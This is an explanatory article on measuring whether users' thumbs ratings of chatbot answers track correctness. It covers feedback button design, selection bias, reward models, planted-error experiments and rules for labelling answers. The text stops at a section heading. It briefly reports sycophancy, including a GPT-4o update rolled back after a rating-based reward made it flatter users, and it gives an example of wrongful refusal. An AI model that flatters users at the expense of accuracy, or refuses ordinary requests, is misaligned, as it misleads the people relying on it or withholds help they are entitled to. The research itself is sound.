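# Measuring whether users' thumbs ratings track the correctness of AI answers

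## What a thumbs rating records and what a correctness check records

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in ordinary language, and most show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button with each answer. A thumbs rating is a user's one-click verdict on an answer or a conversation. Companies collect these ratings because they are cheap and come from real use. The ratings help companies judge their products and are sometimes used to train the language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text) that write the answers.

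A correctness check is done separately from the rating, usually by someone other than the user. The checker compares the same answer with a reliable source and decides whether it is correct. If the checker does not know how the user rated the answer, the verdict is a gold label.

When a set of answers has both thumbs ratings and gold labels, researchers can test whether the two go together. If users tend to approve of correct answers and disapprove of incorrect ones, ratings are an inexpensive but noisy measure of correctness. If not, ratings must measure something else, perhaps satisfaction with the answer or the user's opinion of the product as a whole. A company that treats a rising approval rate as rising accuracy is assuming that ratings track correctness, which it cannot confirm from the ratings alone.

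### The buttons and their wording

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features. Of these, 32 collected feedback from users, most commonly through thumbs. The wording around the buttons varies, and some products show only the icons.

Google labels its thumbs buttons "Good response" and "Bad response". Its *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* invites feedback on answers that are inaccurate or that feel unsafe, and users can add a reason after the click. *Generative AI feedback*, guidance from Amazon's web design system Cloudscape, defines the thumbs as a way to report whether a response was helpful. In OpenAI's ChatGPT, users who tap thumbs down can then select an issue, such as "Safety or Legal concern". None of these companies asks only whether the answer is true,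 which is just one part of what makes an answer good or helpful.

A user who wants to report a false statement can often do so on the form that follows the click. Frik and colleagues found that whenever products listed reasons to choose from, they included aspects of output quality such as relevance, accuracy and tone. But these details are usually optional, and 24 eBay employees who assessed a selection of the forms had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". Products also asked for details much less often after positive feedback than after negative feedback, so a company may learn why a user disliked an answer but usually won't learn why a user liked one.

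A thumbs rating may not be about the answer at all. Frik and colleagues tested a prototype with 13 eBay users, who disagreed on whether the thumbs referred to the text they had just received or to the whole feature. They readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. But some of those asked to imagine a more serious problem, such as a harmful answer, looked for another way to report it, in some cases because they thought the thumbs were only a vote. With 13 users from one shopping site, the study can't show how common each interpretation is, but it does show that the same click can mean different things to different users and that some serious complaints may never be recorded as a thumbs down.

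### When users click, and why

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports the most detailed survey of people who use these buttons. The survey, conducted in May 2023, covered 526 ChatGPT users recruited through social media, online forums and the survey platform Prolific. At that time, clicking either thumb opened a text box, with checkboxes based on the idea that an AI system should be helpful, honest and harmless. By May 2024, OpenAI had replaced the text box that followed a thumbs down with a list of categories.

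Of the respondents, 76% had given a thumbs rating at some point. Among those 400 people, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT, though only 6% said every time. These figures don't represent ChatGPT users in general, because the researchers were looking for people who had submitted feedback and screened the Prolific respondents with a question about it. The self-reported rates also seem high compared with usage logs. In one chat tool for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) counted thumbs ratings on only about 0.6% of turns.

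People also have different reasons for not leaving a rating. Cooper and Zafiroglu asked 78 people why they had not submitted feedback. The most common reasons were not knowing about the option (27 people), lacking time or interest (21), and being satisfied with the performance (17). Only one person said they were dissatisfied but thought feedback would change nothing.

The researchers did not ask the 400 people who had clicked a thumb what they meant by the click. They asked about motives only among the 152 people who had also written a comment, and only for their last comment. Each motive a respondent chose earned one point, and the main motive earned two. "To contribute to AI development" came first with 159 points, followed by feedback on a specific use (94), reporting a technical issue or bug (74) and suggesting features (73). Social or ethical concerns scored 32. The list had no option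 for a false answer, so a respondent who had commented on one would have had to choose something close to it, perhaps the technical issue. When asked separately which feedback was most useful, the same group did mention incorrect information and "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact).

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study, looked more directly at how users judge answers, although it did not collect thumbs ratings. In it, 1,058 people chatted with an AI model about tasks of their own choosing and wrote down their private reactions to its answers. The researchers used a language model to sort each reaction into one of five categories. Plain approval made up 72% of reactions, complaints about missing or irrelevant content 12%, complaints about style 6%, complaints about length or scope 6%, and approval with a wish for a small change 3%. The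 scheme has no category for factual error, so any complaint about a false statement was counted under another heading. The figures therefore don't measure how often users noticed false statements, but they do show that users have many reasons to like or dislike an answer besides its truth.

### What the checker looks at

A gold label is much narrower than a thumbs rating because it records only whether the answer is correct. The checker ignores whether the answer was pleasant to read, too long or different from what the user hoped for. Two competent checkers with the same sources should reach the same verdict, and if they disagree, at least one of them has probably made a mistake or the question was unclear. Users can rate the same answer differently without either being mistaken, because one wanted a summary and the other wanted the details.

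Some answers can't have a gold label. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million messages from May 2024 to June 2025 by what the user wanted. About 49% were "Asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% were "Doing" (requesting output such as an email or a piece of code), and 11% were "Expressing" (neither). A factual question usually has a right answer, but a reply to a greeting has no truth value and a short story has little to check. Any test of ratings against correctness therefore covers only part of what people do with a chatbot, although users can give a thumbs rating to any reply.

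### Four possible cases

With two possible ratings and two possible labels, every checked and rated answer falls into one of four cases.

| | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | An office worker asks for a spreadsheet formula, pastes it in and gets the right total. | Someone asks whether a mouldy loaf is safe to eat once the mould is cut off. The chatbot answers, rightly, that it is not. The person was hoping for a yes. |
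| **Incorrect answer** | A quiz player asks for the capital of Australia. The chatbot answers Sydney and adds a lively paragraph about the harbour. | A diner asks for a 15% tip on an $80 bill. The chatbot answers $15, and the diner works out that it should be $12. |

The rating and the label agree for the spreadsheet and the tip, and disagree for the loaf and the capital. Agreement does not prove that the user recognized whether the answer was correct. The diner might have clicked thumbs down because the answer included three paragraphs on the etiquette of tipping, and the rating would still match the label. An accidental match is just as useful for predicting correctness, but it may not last, because a new version of the chatbot might make the same mistakes in shorter answers that users no longer rate down.

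Measuring whether ratings track correctness requires comparing the share of correct answers that get a thumbs up with the share of incorrect answers that do. Counting how often the rating and the correctness check agree is not enough. If a chatbot is right nine times out of ten and its users approve of every answer, the two agree on 90% of answers, but the ratings contain no information about correctness because users approve of incorrect answers just as often.

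### Reasons to expect a link, and reasons to doubt one

There is good reason to expect users to catch mistakes often. Some know the field they are asking about, programmers can run the code they receive, and people who ask for an edit of their own text can compare the result with the original. Chatterji and colleagues found that about two-thirds of writing requests asked for changes to text the user supplied. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 78% of respondents agreed that they were confident in their ability to evaluate systems like ChatGPT and give feedback on them. But this confidence doesn't show that they judge answers accurately. It was higher among people who often followed AI topics, who are not necessarily better at spotting an error about medicine or tax.

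The main reason to doubt that thumbs ratings track correctness is that people tend to ask about things they do not know. Chatterji and colleagues illustrate the "Asking" category with questions such as who was president after Lincoln. A user who does not know the answer has little basis for recognizing a wrong name. About 10% of all messages were requests for tutoring or teaching, where the user is by definition the one who knows less. Only 4% were about computer programming, where users can often test an answer easily. A false answer can also be as fluent, well organized and polite as a true one, so its style gives the reader little help in judging it.

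A user can also rate an answer as soon as it appears, and may discover a mistake only days later, after taking a quiz or filing a tax return. Cooper and Zafiroglu noted that ChatGPT users could not change their feedback after submitting it, and Frik and colleagues found the same limitation in many other products. The original thumbs up then stays in place even after the user discovers the mistake.

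Thumbs ratings and correctness could also be negatively correlated. If users reward sycophancy, where a model tells them what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, incorrect answers that flatter them could earn more approval than correct answers that don't.

Satisfaction figures alone cannot show whether answers are correct. Chatterji and colleagues estimated satisfaction from the tone of the user's next message, and found that "Asking" messages drew a higher ratio of good to bad reactions than "Doing" messages. Direct feedback from users was also more favorable for "Asking" messages. ChatGPT may be better at answering questions than at producing finished work. Or users may see at once when a picture or a program is not what they wanted, but be unable to see when a fact is wrong. Both explanations predict the same ratings, so someone has to check the answers to tell which is right.

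### How companies use the ratings

The simplest way to use thumbs ratings is to track the share of thumbs up each week on a dashboard and look for sudden drops. A company can also compare two versions of a model by giving each to a different group of users and seeing which gets more approval. Individual ratings can also help a company find problems. Google, for example, uses trained staff to review feedback alongside the conversation it belongs to.

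Ratings can also be used for training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists training models among the purposes of thumbs feedback, along with analysing how well the company's services work and studying user behaviour. Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs click allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Neither company explains on these pages how much weight a rating carries, or whether anyone checks the answer first.

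One way to train a chatbot on human judgments is to use a reward model, a second model that learns from examples of what people approved or preferred and predicts how much they would approve of a new answer. The developer uses these scores to make the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answers that score highly. The examples often come from people choosing the better of two answers, but they can also include thumbs ratings.

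A reward model learns from people's judgments, so if users approve of confident mistakes, it will tend to score those mistakes highly, and the chatbot will learn to make more of them. OpenAI said that a reward signal based partly on thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update that it rolled back in 2025. Where the right answer is known, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward the chatbot for matching it instead of for predicted approval.

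User feedback can also help improve accuracy if it includes more than a thumbs rating. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI took answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as non-factual, added comparisons labelled for the purpose, and used both to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to hallucination than GPT-3.5. Those users had told OpenAI that the problem was factual, which a thumbs down alone does not show.

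## Choosing the answers and collecting the ratings

To test whether thumbs ratings track correctness, researchers need answers that have both a rating and a gold label. They can check answers that users have already rated unprompted, which shows whether the clicks a company already has predict correctness. They can ask users to rate a random sample of answers, which shows whether users in general, including the many who never click, prefer correct answers. They can also plant errors in answers and have people rate them, which shows whether a mistake in itself makes people less likely to approve.

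### Checking answers that users chose to rate

The cheapest design uses a chatbot's logs. Researchers take the answers that have a thumbs rating and have checkers label each one for correctness without seeing the rating. The questions come from users who wanted the answers for their own purposes, and the ratings are the same ones that appear on the company's dashboard.

Rated answers are scarce, however. The 0.6% of turns rated in *Reading Between the Lines* amounts to only about 200 clicks by 372 software developers at Google over nine weeks in 2025, or roughly one click for every two developers, even though the sample included only people who had made more than 10 requests. As a substitute, the researchers used a language model to detect reactions in the developers' next messages. It found frustration in about 7% of messages and praise in about 1%, more than 13 times as many reactions as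 the thumbs had provided. But the researchers acknowledge that these reactions, like thumbs ratings, reflect what developers thought of an answer, not whether it was correct.

Users choose which answers to rate, so rated answers may also differ from unrated ones, a problem called selection bias. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied which prompts draw feedback, although they used follow-up messages such as "Great job!" rather than thumbs clicks. They compared two collections of conversations: LMSYS, from a website where people compare models, and WildChat, from a free chatbot whose users shared their logs in return for access.

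In both collections, the prompts that drew praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read examples and found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. In WildChat, the prompts that drew praise had the highest average quality, perhaps because users were pleased to get a good answer to a hard, specific request. In LMSYS, they had the lowest average quality. Many were attempts at "jailbreaking", or getting a model to break its own rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue.

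Praised answers would therefore come from a different mix of requests than the chatbot's answers as a whole, and the difference would vary between products. These patterns are approximate, because Liu and colleagues used a language model to find the feedback. When they tested it on conversations they had labelled by hand, it correctly sorted only 55% of messages into positive, negative or no feedback. Selection can make the link between ratings and correctness look stronger or weaker, but their results can't show which, because they did not check whether the answers were correct.

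### How clicking habits change the result

Suppose a chatbot gives 80,000 correct answers and 20,000 incorrect ones. Users like 90% of the correct answers and 70% of the incorrect ones. If every user gave a rating, the gap between these shares, called the difference in approval, would be 20 percentage points.

Few users rate answers, and those who dislike an answer may be more likely to rate it. The table shows what researchers would find if users rated 1% of the answers they liked and 5% of those they disliked, and what they would find if users rated only 1% of the incorrect answers they disliked.

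| | Correct answers: up / down | Share up | Incorrect answers: up / down | Share up | Difference in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every user gives a rating | 72,000 / 8,000 | 90% | 14,000 / 6,000 | 70% | 20 points |
| 1% of likes and 5% of dislikes become clicks | 720 / 400 | 64% | 140 / 300 | 32% | 32 points |
| As above, but only 1% of dislikes of incorrect answers become clicks | 720 / 400 | 64% | 140 / 60 | 70% | −6 points |

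Users' opinions are the same in all three rows. In the second row, dislikes are five times as likely as likes to appear in the data. This lowers approval of both correct and incorrect answers, but more so for incorrect ones because users dislike more of them. As a result, the ratings appear to detect errors better than users' opinions actually do.

In the third row, incorrect answers seem to get better ratings than correct ones. This could happen if people who dislike a correct answer, perhaps because it gave them bad news, are annoyed enough to click, while people who suspect an error look elsewhere without rating. Collecting more clicks would not help. If people kept the same habits, the difference would still be minus 6 points with ten million answers, and the wrong result would only look more certain.

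The odds ratio is less sensitive to some of this bias. The odds of a thumbs up are the number of thumbs up divided by the number of thumbs down, and the odds ratio is the odds for correct answers divided by the odds for incorrect ones. If every user gave a rating, the odds would be 9 for correct answers and about 2.3 for incorrect ones, for an odds ratio of 3.9. In the second row both odds are one fifth as large, so the odds ratio is still 3.9. But in the third row it is 0.8, so a reader would wrongly conclude that users prefer incorrect answers. The odds ratio is reliable here only if the extra clicking by dissatisfied users is the same for correct and incorrect answers. A company can't check this from the ratings alone, because it doesn't know what the users who didn't rate thought.

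### How Amazon estimated the missing ratings

In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Zhao, Patterson and colleagues at Amazon tried to correct for missing ratings in one of the company's chatbots. They wanted to know whether users were more satisfied after Amazon updated the model between February and March 2025. In February, users rated 58 of 1,413 answers, giving 10 a thumbs up and 48 a thumbs down. In March, they rated 212 of 6,616, with 31 up and 181 down.

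The share of ratings that were thumbs up fell slightly, from 17% to 15%. But when the researchers adjusted a sample of 134 ratings for differences between users, such as how long they had been at the company, they estimated that the update had raised the feedback score by 0.164. They then used 3,302 questions, most of them unrated, and estimated that the update had instead lowered the score by 0.059. Both estimates were statistically significant.

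The second estimate used a surrogate index, a method from economics that fills in a missing outcome with a prediction. Language models scored the chatbot's answers on six qualities, such as whether an answer kept to its source articles and whether it covered every part of the question. The researchers used the rated answers to learn how these scores related to thumbs ratings. They then predicted ratings for answers given before and after the update and compared the averages. After the update, answers kept less closely to their sources, were less relevant and covered less of the question, so the predicted ratings fell.

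The method depends on three assumptions:

- **Surrogacy:** the update affects ratings only through the six scores. This would be false if the update also changed the chatbot's tone or speed and users cared about that.
- **Unconfoundedness:** nothing else that affects ratings differs between the two versions. The researchers argue that users did not choose their version, but every user got the old one in February and the new one in March. The number of questions more than quadrupled between those months, so the users and their questions may have changed too.
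- **Comparability:** the scores predict ratings equally well for answers that users rated and answers that they did not.

Automated scores can miss things that matter to users, which is a problem for the surrogacy assumption. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models revised answers with or without seeing the user's feedback. Revisions made without the feedback fixed the user's complaint less often, but an LLM judge (a language model used to grade answers) preferred them in most tests.

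The comparability assumption matters most here, because it largely assumes there is no selection bias left to correct. In the example of 100,000 answers, suppose a company had a score that measured correctness perfectly and used it to predict ratings. If the company fitted its predictions to the clicks in the second row of the table, it would predict 64% approval for correct answers and 32% for incorrect ones. Applying those predictions to all 100,000 answers would fill in every missing rating, but the difference would still be 32 points, so the method would remove none of the bias.

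Zhao and colleagues suggest that their second estimate, from the surrogate index, is less biased, partly because it was more conservative. For one group of questions, ratings alone gave an estimated fall of 0.362, while the surrogate index gave a fall of 0.029. But predictions based on weak evidence tend to stay close to the average, so a smaller estimate is not necessarily less biased. The researchers could have tested the method by asking some of the silent users for a rating. Without that test, their study shows that the choice of method can reverse the conclusion, but not which conclusion is right.

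### Asking for ratings on a random sample

A more direct solution is to choose the answers before anyone has rated them. The chatbot selects answers at random and asks each user for a thumbs rating, and checkers label the same answers as correct or incorrect. Researchers also need labels for the answers whose users ignored the request, to see whether errors were more common among those answers.

If everyone replied, this would give the true 20-point difference in the example, apart from chance variation, but some people will ignore the request. Suppose the company asks users to rate 10,000 of the 100,000 answers, and that 20% of users who liked their answer reply, compared with 30% of those who disliked it. Approval would be 86% for correct answers and 61% for incorrect ones, a difference of 25 points. This is much closer to the true difference than 32 points, because dissatisfied users are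 one and a half times as likely as satisfied users to give a rating, rather than five times. A short request that takes one click to answer should help keep the two reply rates close.

Asking people for ratings may also change how they judge answers. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues repeatedly surveyed eight people about their chatbot use over two weeks. One participant said the questions had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed her, and she became more critical of its feedback. Researchers can limit this effect by asking each person rarely. They can also compare requested ratings with those that similar users give unprompted.

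Another option is to recruit people who agree to rate every answer. Researchers built the public data set PRISM this way. Paid participants wrote an opening message, received answers from up to four models, and rated each answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. Participants could not skip answers they felt indifferent about, which left much less room for selection bias. But they were not using a chatbot for their own needs, and the study told them what kind of conversation to have. About 61% of the conversations were about the participant's values or a controversial topic, which often have no correct answer to check.

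If a company has only unprompted ratings, it can weight each one by the inverse of the chance that the user would leave it. A rating that the user had a 1% chance of leaving counts as 100 answers, and one with a 5% chance counts as 20. In the second row of the table, the 720 thumbs up for correct answers would then count as 72,000 and the 400 thumbs down as 8,000. The same weighting would correct the counts for incorrect answers, and the difference would return to 20 points.

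These weights depend on whether the user liked the answer, which the company knows only for users who clicked. It can estimate the chance of a click from information it has about everyone, such as the topic, the length of the conversation and how often the user has clicked before. This helps if, for example, programmers click more often than students. But the estimate can't distinguish satisfied users who did not click from dissatisfied ones. Even knowing which answers are correct would not help, because weighting by correctness would multiply all the ratings of correct answers by the same number, and their approval would stay at 64%.

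A random sample can supply some of the missing information if users who did not click are willing to say whether they liked the answer. The company can then estimate how often likes and dislikes lead to clicks, separately for correct and incorrect answers, and use those rates to weight a much larger set of ordinary ratings. The rates need regular updating because clicking habits may change when the company moves the buttons or attracts new users. Weighting cannot account for groups who never click, and it is unreliable when clicks are very rare. If the chance of a click is one in a thousand, each rating counts as 1,000 answers, so a few unusual users can decide the result.

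### Planting known errors

To test whether errors cause disapproval, researchers can write two versions of an answer that differ only in whether they contain an error, and randomly assign each participant to one version. If approval is lower for the incorrect version, the error is the likely reason. Even a perfect random sample of a chatbot's answers can't show this, because the chatbot may make most of its mistakes on difficult questions, and users may dislike its answers to those questions for other reasons, such as their length. The experiment also needs fewer participants when errors are rare. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 1,000 answers will include only about 50 mistakes, whereas an experiment can include as many as the researchers want.

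The correct and flawed versions of an answer need to be very similar. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people received recommendations from an AI assistant in scenarios such as setting up a smart lock. Every answer was about 200 words long, with one paragraph for each of three decisions. To plant an error, the researchers replaced one paragraph with another of similar length and structure that broke a firm requirement of the scenario, so readers could not identify the flawed answer by its length or layout. Because the scenario included the requirement, the experiment tests whether people notice a conflict with something they already know, not whether they would recognize a false statement about an unfamiliar subject. People often ask chatbots about unfamiliar subjects.

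Prepared answers should also appear on screen the same way as ordinary ones. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. When someone entered a prompt that a model had already answered, the website randomly chose whether to generate a new answer, which appeared gradually, or show the stored one all at once. Among votes that picked a winner, the 265 texts that appeared both ways won 57% when they appeared gradually but only 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters were also more likely to call the same text incorrect when it appeared all at once. They were choosing between two answers, so the effect on thumbs ratings could be smaller. Still, if planted errors appeared instantly and correct answers were generated live, users might seem to notice the errors when they were only reacting to the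 speed.

Experiments can vary the whole assistant instead of a single answer. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of the same model, including one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged that version's answers to factual questions, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions. Yet participants found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. This shows that people can prefer a less accurate assistant, but not that they failed to notice errors. Participants were discussing opinions or getting feedback on their own emails, not asking factual questions, and the versions also differed in how readily they disagreed with the user.

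The main weakness of planted errors is that they may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students decided whether to accept each of eight AI writing suggestions, some sound and some deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion recommended a structure that was wrong for a proposal. With so few suggestions, the results depend heavily on how obvious those particular flaws are. Researchers can reduce this problem by collecting real mistakes from a chatbot's logs and writing corrected versions. They should also keep errors fairly rare, since participants who notice several may become more suspicious than ordinary users. Even then, the experiment measures the effect of the errors it included, and can't show how much approval differs between correct and incorrect answers across the whole product.

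### Rating an answer or a conversation

All three designs work best when each rating applies to a single answer. If users rate a whole conversation, the researchers have to decide what makes a conversation correct. Suppose they require every answer to be right, and the chatbot is right 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, about 74% of conversations with six answers will contain no errors, but only about 60% of those with ten.

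Conversation length can make ratings and correctness correlate even if users never notice a mistake. In *Reading Between the Lines*, conversations in which developers expressed frustration lasted about ten turns on average, compared with about six for those in which they expressed satisfaction. Longer conversations would also contain more errors, so length would be a confounder, a factor related to both ratings and correctness. Researchers who have only conversation ratings should therefore compare conversations of similar length.

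Even when users rate each answer separately, they may click thumbs down on the fifth out of frustration with the first four. Asking "Was this answer helpful?" at least makes clear that the rating is for a single answer. Researchers can also limit the test to the first answer in each conversation, but this leaves out the follow-up questions in which users challenge a mistake.

### Rating at once or after use

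Since users may discover a mistake only after rating an answer, researchers also have to decide when to ask for the rating. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 128 people talked with an assistant that was helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of the two, and got no feedback afterwards. The assistants were about equally persuasive, moving participants' confidence toward the assistant's position by 46, 45 and 43 percentage points respectively. Participants did not rely less on the unhelpful assistant as the experiment went on. In an otherwise identical experiment where people got feedback after each conversation, they came to rely on the assistants to different degrees. The experiments measured persuasion, not ratings, but they suggest that a thumbs up given straight away may show only that the answer was convincing.

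Gebreegziabher and colleagues compared immediate and later ratings of the same conversations. Their browser extension asked people to rate a conversation when it ended, and again when they opened an email that seemed related to it. They collected both ratings for 71 conversations, an average of 44 hours apart. Participants changed their accuracy rating for 23 of these conversations, lowering it for 20. One participant had confidently repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

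The study was very small, and the change in accuracy ratings was not statistically significant. The fall in trust was only narrowly significant. Around 69% of the conversations were about homework or assignments, so the results may not apply to other uses. The researchers did not check the answers, so they can't say whether the later ratings were closer to the truth.

Fewer people will reply if they are asked for a rating later, and those who had a bad experience may be more likely to reply. A user may also blame a correct answer for a disappointing result, such as a good recipe that they cooked badly. Researchers who want to know what a product's existing ratings mean should collect ratings when users normally give them. If they also ask the same people again later, they can see whether the link with correctness becomes stronger after people have used the answers. If it does, users can judge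 correctness once they have more information, and the company could get ratings that track correctness better by asking later.

### Repeat raters and consent

Some people rate far more answers than others, and they may care about different things. According to *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), 16% of users gave no weight to accuracy when choosing between responses, while a user at the 75th percentile gave it 1.6 times the average weight. The 16% figure depends on the statistical model, which did not allow for people who prefer less accurate answers. If users differ this much, a few frequent raters could make ratings seem closely related to correctness, or unrelated to it. The mix of people who leave feedback may also change over time, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) caution about Claude's feedback data in *Who's in Charge?*.

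The simplest solution is to use one randomly chosen rating from each person. This gives every rater equal influence but discards data. Researchers can instead keep all the ratings and compare how each person rated correct and incorrect answers. This avoids a false link between ratings and correctness that could arise if generous raters tended to ask easy questions, which the chatbot usually gets right, and strict raters tended to ask hard ones. The comparison works only for people who have rated both correct and incorrect answers.

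Researchers also need permission to read the conversations, because a checker usually can't judge an answer without the question and what came before it. Users who agree may differ from those who refuse, which is another source of selection bias. For example, people may be more reluctant to share questions about health or money, and a chatbot may be more or less accurate on those subjects than on others. Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked for permission case by case before collecting participants' browsing history. This gives people more control, but if researchers asked for conversations in the same way, users could withhold the ones that went badly. Asking once, before the conversation starts, prevents the decision from depending on the answer or the rating.

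Checkers should receive the conversation without the user's name or other identifying details, as long as they can still judge the answer. Experiments with planted errors avoid most of these privacy problems because the researchers write the questions and answers themselves. But they have to tell participants afterwards which statements were false, so that nobody leaves the experiment believing them.

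## Labelling each answer true or false independently of the rating

Each answer needs a gold label of true or false. Researchers should decide how to assign these labels before anyone looks at the ratings. Otherwise they might resolve doubtful cases in whichever way gives the result they expect.

### Removing requests with no true answer

The first step is to set aside greetings, requests for poems or opinions, and other prompts that have no true answer. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) grouped requests from real conversations in the LMSYS collection by topic. They dropped the groups that consisted mainly of requests for stories or code, because they considered such output hard to judge objectively. A study of thumbs ratings should probably keep the code, because checkers can often run a program to see whether it works.

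Some questions look factual but have no single answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) dropped 101 of 1,218 factual questions at one stage of cleaning, mostly because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. People who write test questions can also reword them. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) narrowed a question about which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Researchers who study real ratings can't reword a question, because the user rated an answer to the original, so they can only keep it or exclude it.

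Whoever decides which requests to exclude should see the request but not the answer. A checker who has read the answer to a vague question may label the answer incorrect if it is wrong, but exclude the question as unanswerable if the answer is plausible.

### Writing the rule for correctness

Checkers need a written rule for borderline cases. One model, asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913, answered 180, while the reference answer was 200. To settle such cases, Haas and colleagues gave each numerical question its own acceptable range. Counts up to about 50 had to match exactly. Medium-sized quantities could be off by about 1%, and those above 10,000 by about 5%.

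The rule also has to cover answers that hedge. Under Haas and colleagues' rule, an answer can mention several possibilities as long as it settles on one, and the checker judges that one. An answer that doesn't settle on one counts as "not attempted", so a model can't get credit by listing every plausible name.

Under their rule, the grader ignores anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference. This makes sense for testing whether a model knows a fact, but it does not suit a study of ratings, because a user sees the whole answer and may click thumbs down over a false sentence in the third paragraph. A checker who ignored that paragraph would label the answer correct, and the user would seem to have rejected a correct answer.

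The definition of an error can greatly change the results. Ren and colleagues found hallucinations in 251 of 800 answers, or 31%, but they used the word broadly. In 85 of these cases, the answer conflicted with the request, for example by describing amphetamines to someone who had asked how to make them. Only 157 answers, about 20% of the total, conflicted with facts.

### Answers that make many claims

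Suppose someone asks how to roast a chicken and gets an answer with ten claims. Nine are true, but the tenth gives the safe internal temperature as 55°C instead of 74°C. A checker who labels an answer false if it contains any material error would label this one false, while a checker who reports the share of true claims would score it 90%.

If the temperature were right and the only mistake were a cookbook's publication year, the score would still be 90%, even though that mistake is harmless and a wrong temperature could make someone ill. The first rule can distinguish the two mistakes if "material error" means an error that could change what the reader does or concludes about the question.

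Under the first rule, length can again be a confounder, because long answers, like long conversations, are more likely to contain an error. Reporting the share of true claims avoids this, but it gives each answer a percentage, and calculating the difference in approval requires labelling each answer either correct or incorrect.

The best option is to label every claim, note which errors are material, and calculate both measures. Claims can be hard to separate, so Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, labelled whole sentences instead and failed a sentence if any part of it failed. Checkers also need to look for missing information, because an answer can be dangerous even if every statement in it is true. For example, instructions for mixing cleaning products might leave out a warning about toxic gas. Checking each claim would not reveal this, so the rule should count an omission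 as a material error if it makes the answer unsafe or unworkable.

### Separating errors from refusals

Not every answer to a factual question is correct or incorrect, because the chatbot may decline to answer. A study of ratings needs at least five codes:

| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | A user asks for the capital of Australia, and the chatbot answers Canberra. |
| Incorrect | The chatbot answers Sydney. |
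| "I don't know" | The chatbot replies that it is not sure. |
| Justified refusal | A user asks for a stranger's home address, and the chatbot declines. |
| Wrongful refusal | A user asks how to kill a frozen program on a laptop, and the chatbot declines because it treats the request as violent. |

Haas and colleagues' benchmark is a good example to follow because it separates "incorrect" from "not attempted". In their 2025 tests, which did not allow models to search the web, Claude Opus 4 attempted only about 36% of the questions and gave wrong answers to about 16% of all questions, compared with 63% for GPT-4o. It also answered fewer questions correctly (19%, compared with 34% for GPT-4o), so it would seem less reliable if unattempted questions were labelled "incorrect".

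"Not attempted" is still too broad for a study of ratings, because it covers both honest uncertainty and refusals. Checkers can split it into three codes for honest uncertainty, justified refusals and wrongful refusals. To separate the two kinds of refusal, they need a written policy on what the chatbot should decline. Researchers then compare approval of correct and incorrect answers only, and report the other three codes separately, since users may rate a refusal very differently from a false statement.

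Some benchmarks use other codes that may be useful. Jackson and colleagues use "partially correct" for an answer that is right but not precise enough, such as 25 when the question asks for one decimal place and the correct answer is 24.8. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses "unknown" when the grader can't tell whether the answer matches the reference. Without such a code, checkers have to guess, and their guesses look like ordinary labels.

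Benchmarks also differ in how they score wrong answers that express uncertainty. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) treats them as errors but not as hallucinations. A study of ratings should label them incorrect and record that the chatbot expressed uncertainty, because this may affect how users react to the mistake.

### Hiding the rating and the model

Checkers should see the question, the earlier conversation and the answer, but not the rating. A checker who knows that a user clicked thumbs down may search harder for a mistake, and so be more likely to find one. This would create a link between the ratings and the true/false labels even if users had clicked at random. Messages after the answer can also reveal the user's opinion, so researchers should remove them. They should also hide the model's name, because a checker may trust one company's model more than another's.

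*Halluverse-M^3* (2026) took a similar precaution. Its researchers planted errors in texts, and annotators compared the original and edited versions without knowing which kind of error to expect.

An answer's appearance can also influence checkers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and LLM judges. Checkers should therefore read the answer as plain text and look up any source it cites.

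The text being labelled must be the answer that the user rated, not a new one obtained by sending the same question to the model through its API, the interface that developers use. A model's answers to the same question vary, and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns in its title that results from the API may not apply to the chatbot.

### Two checkers, a third for disputes, and a record

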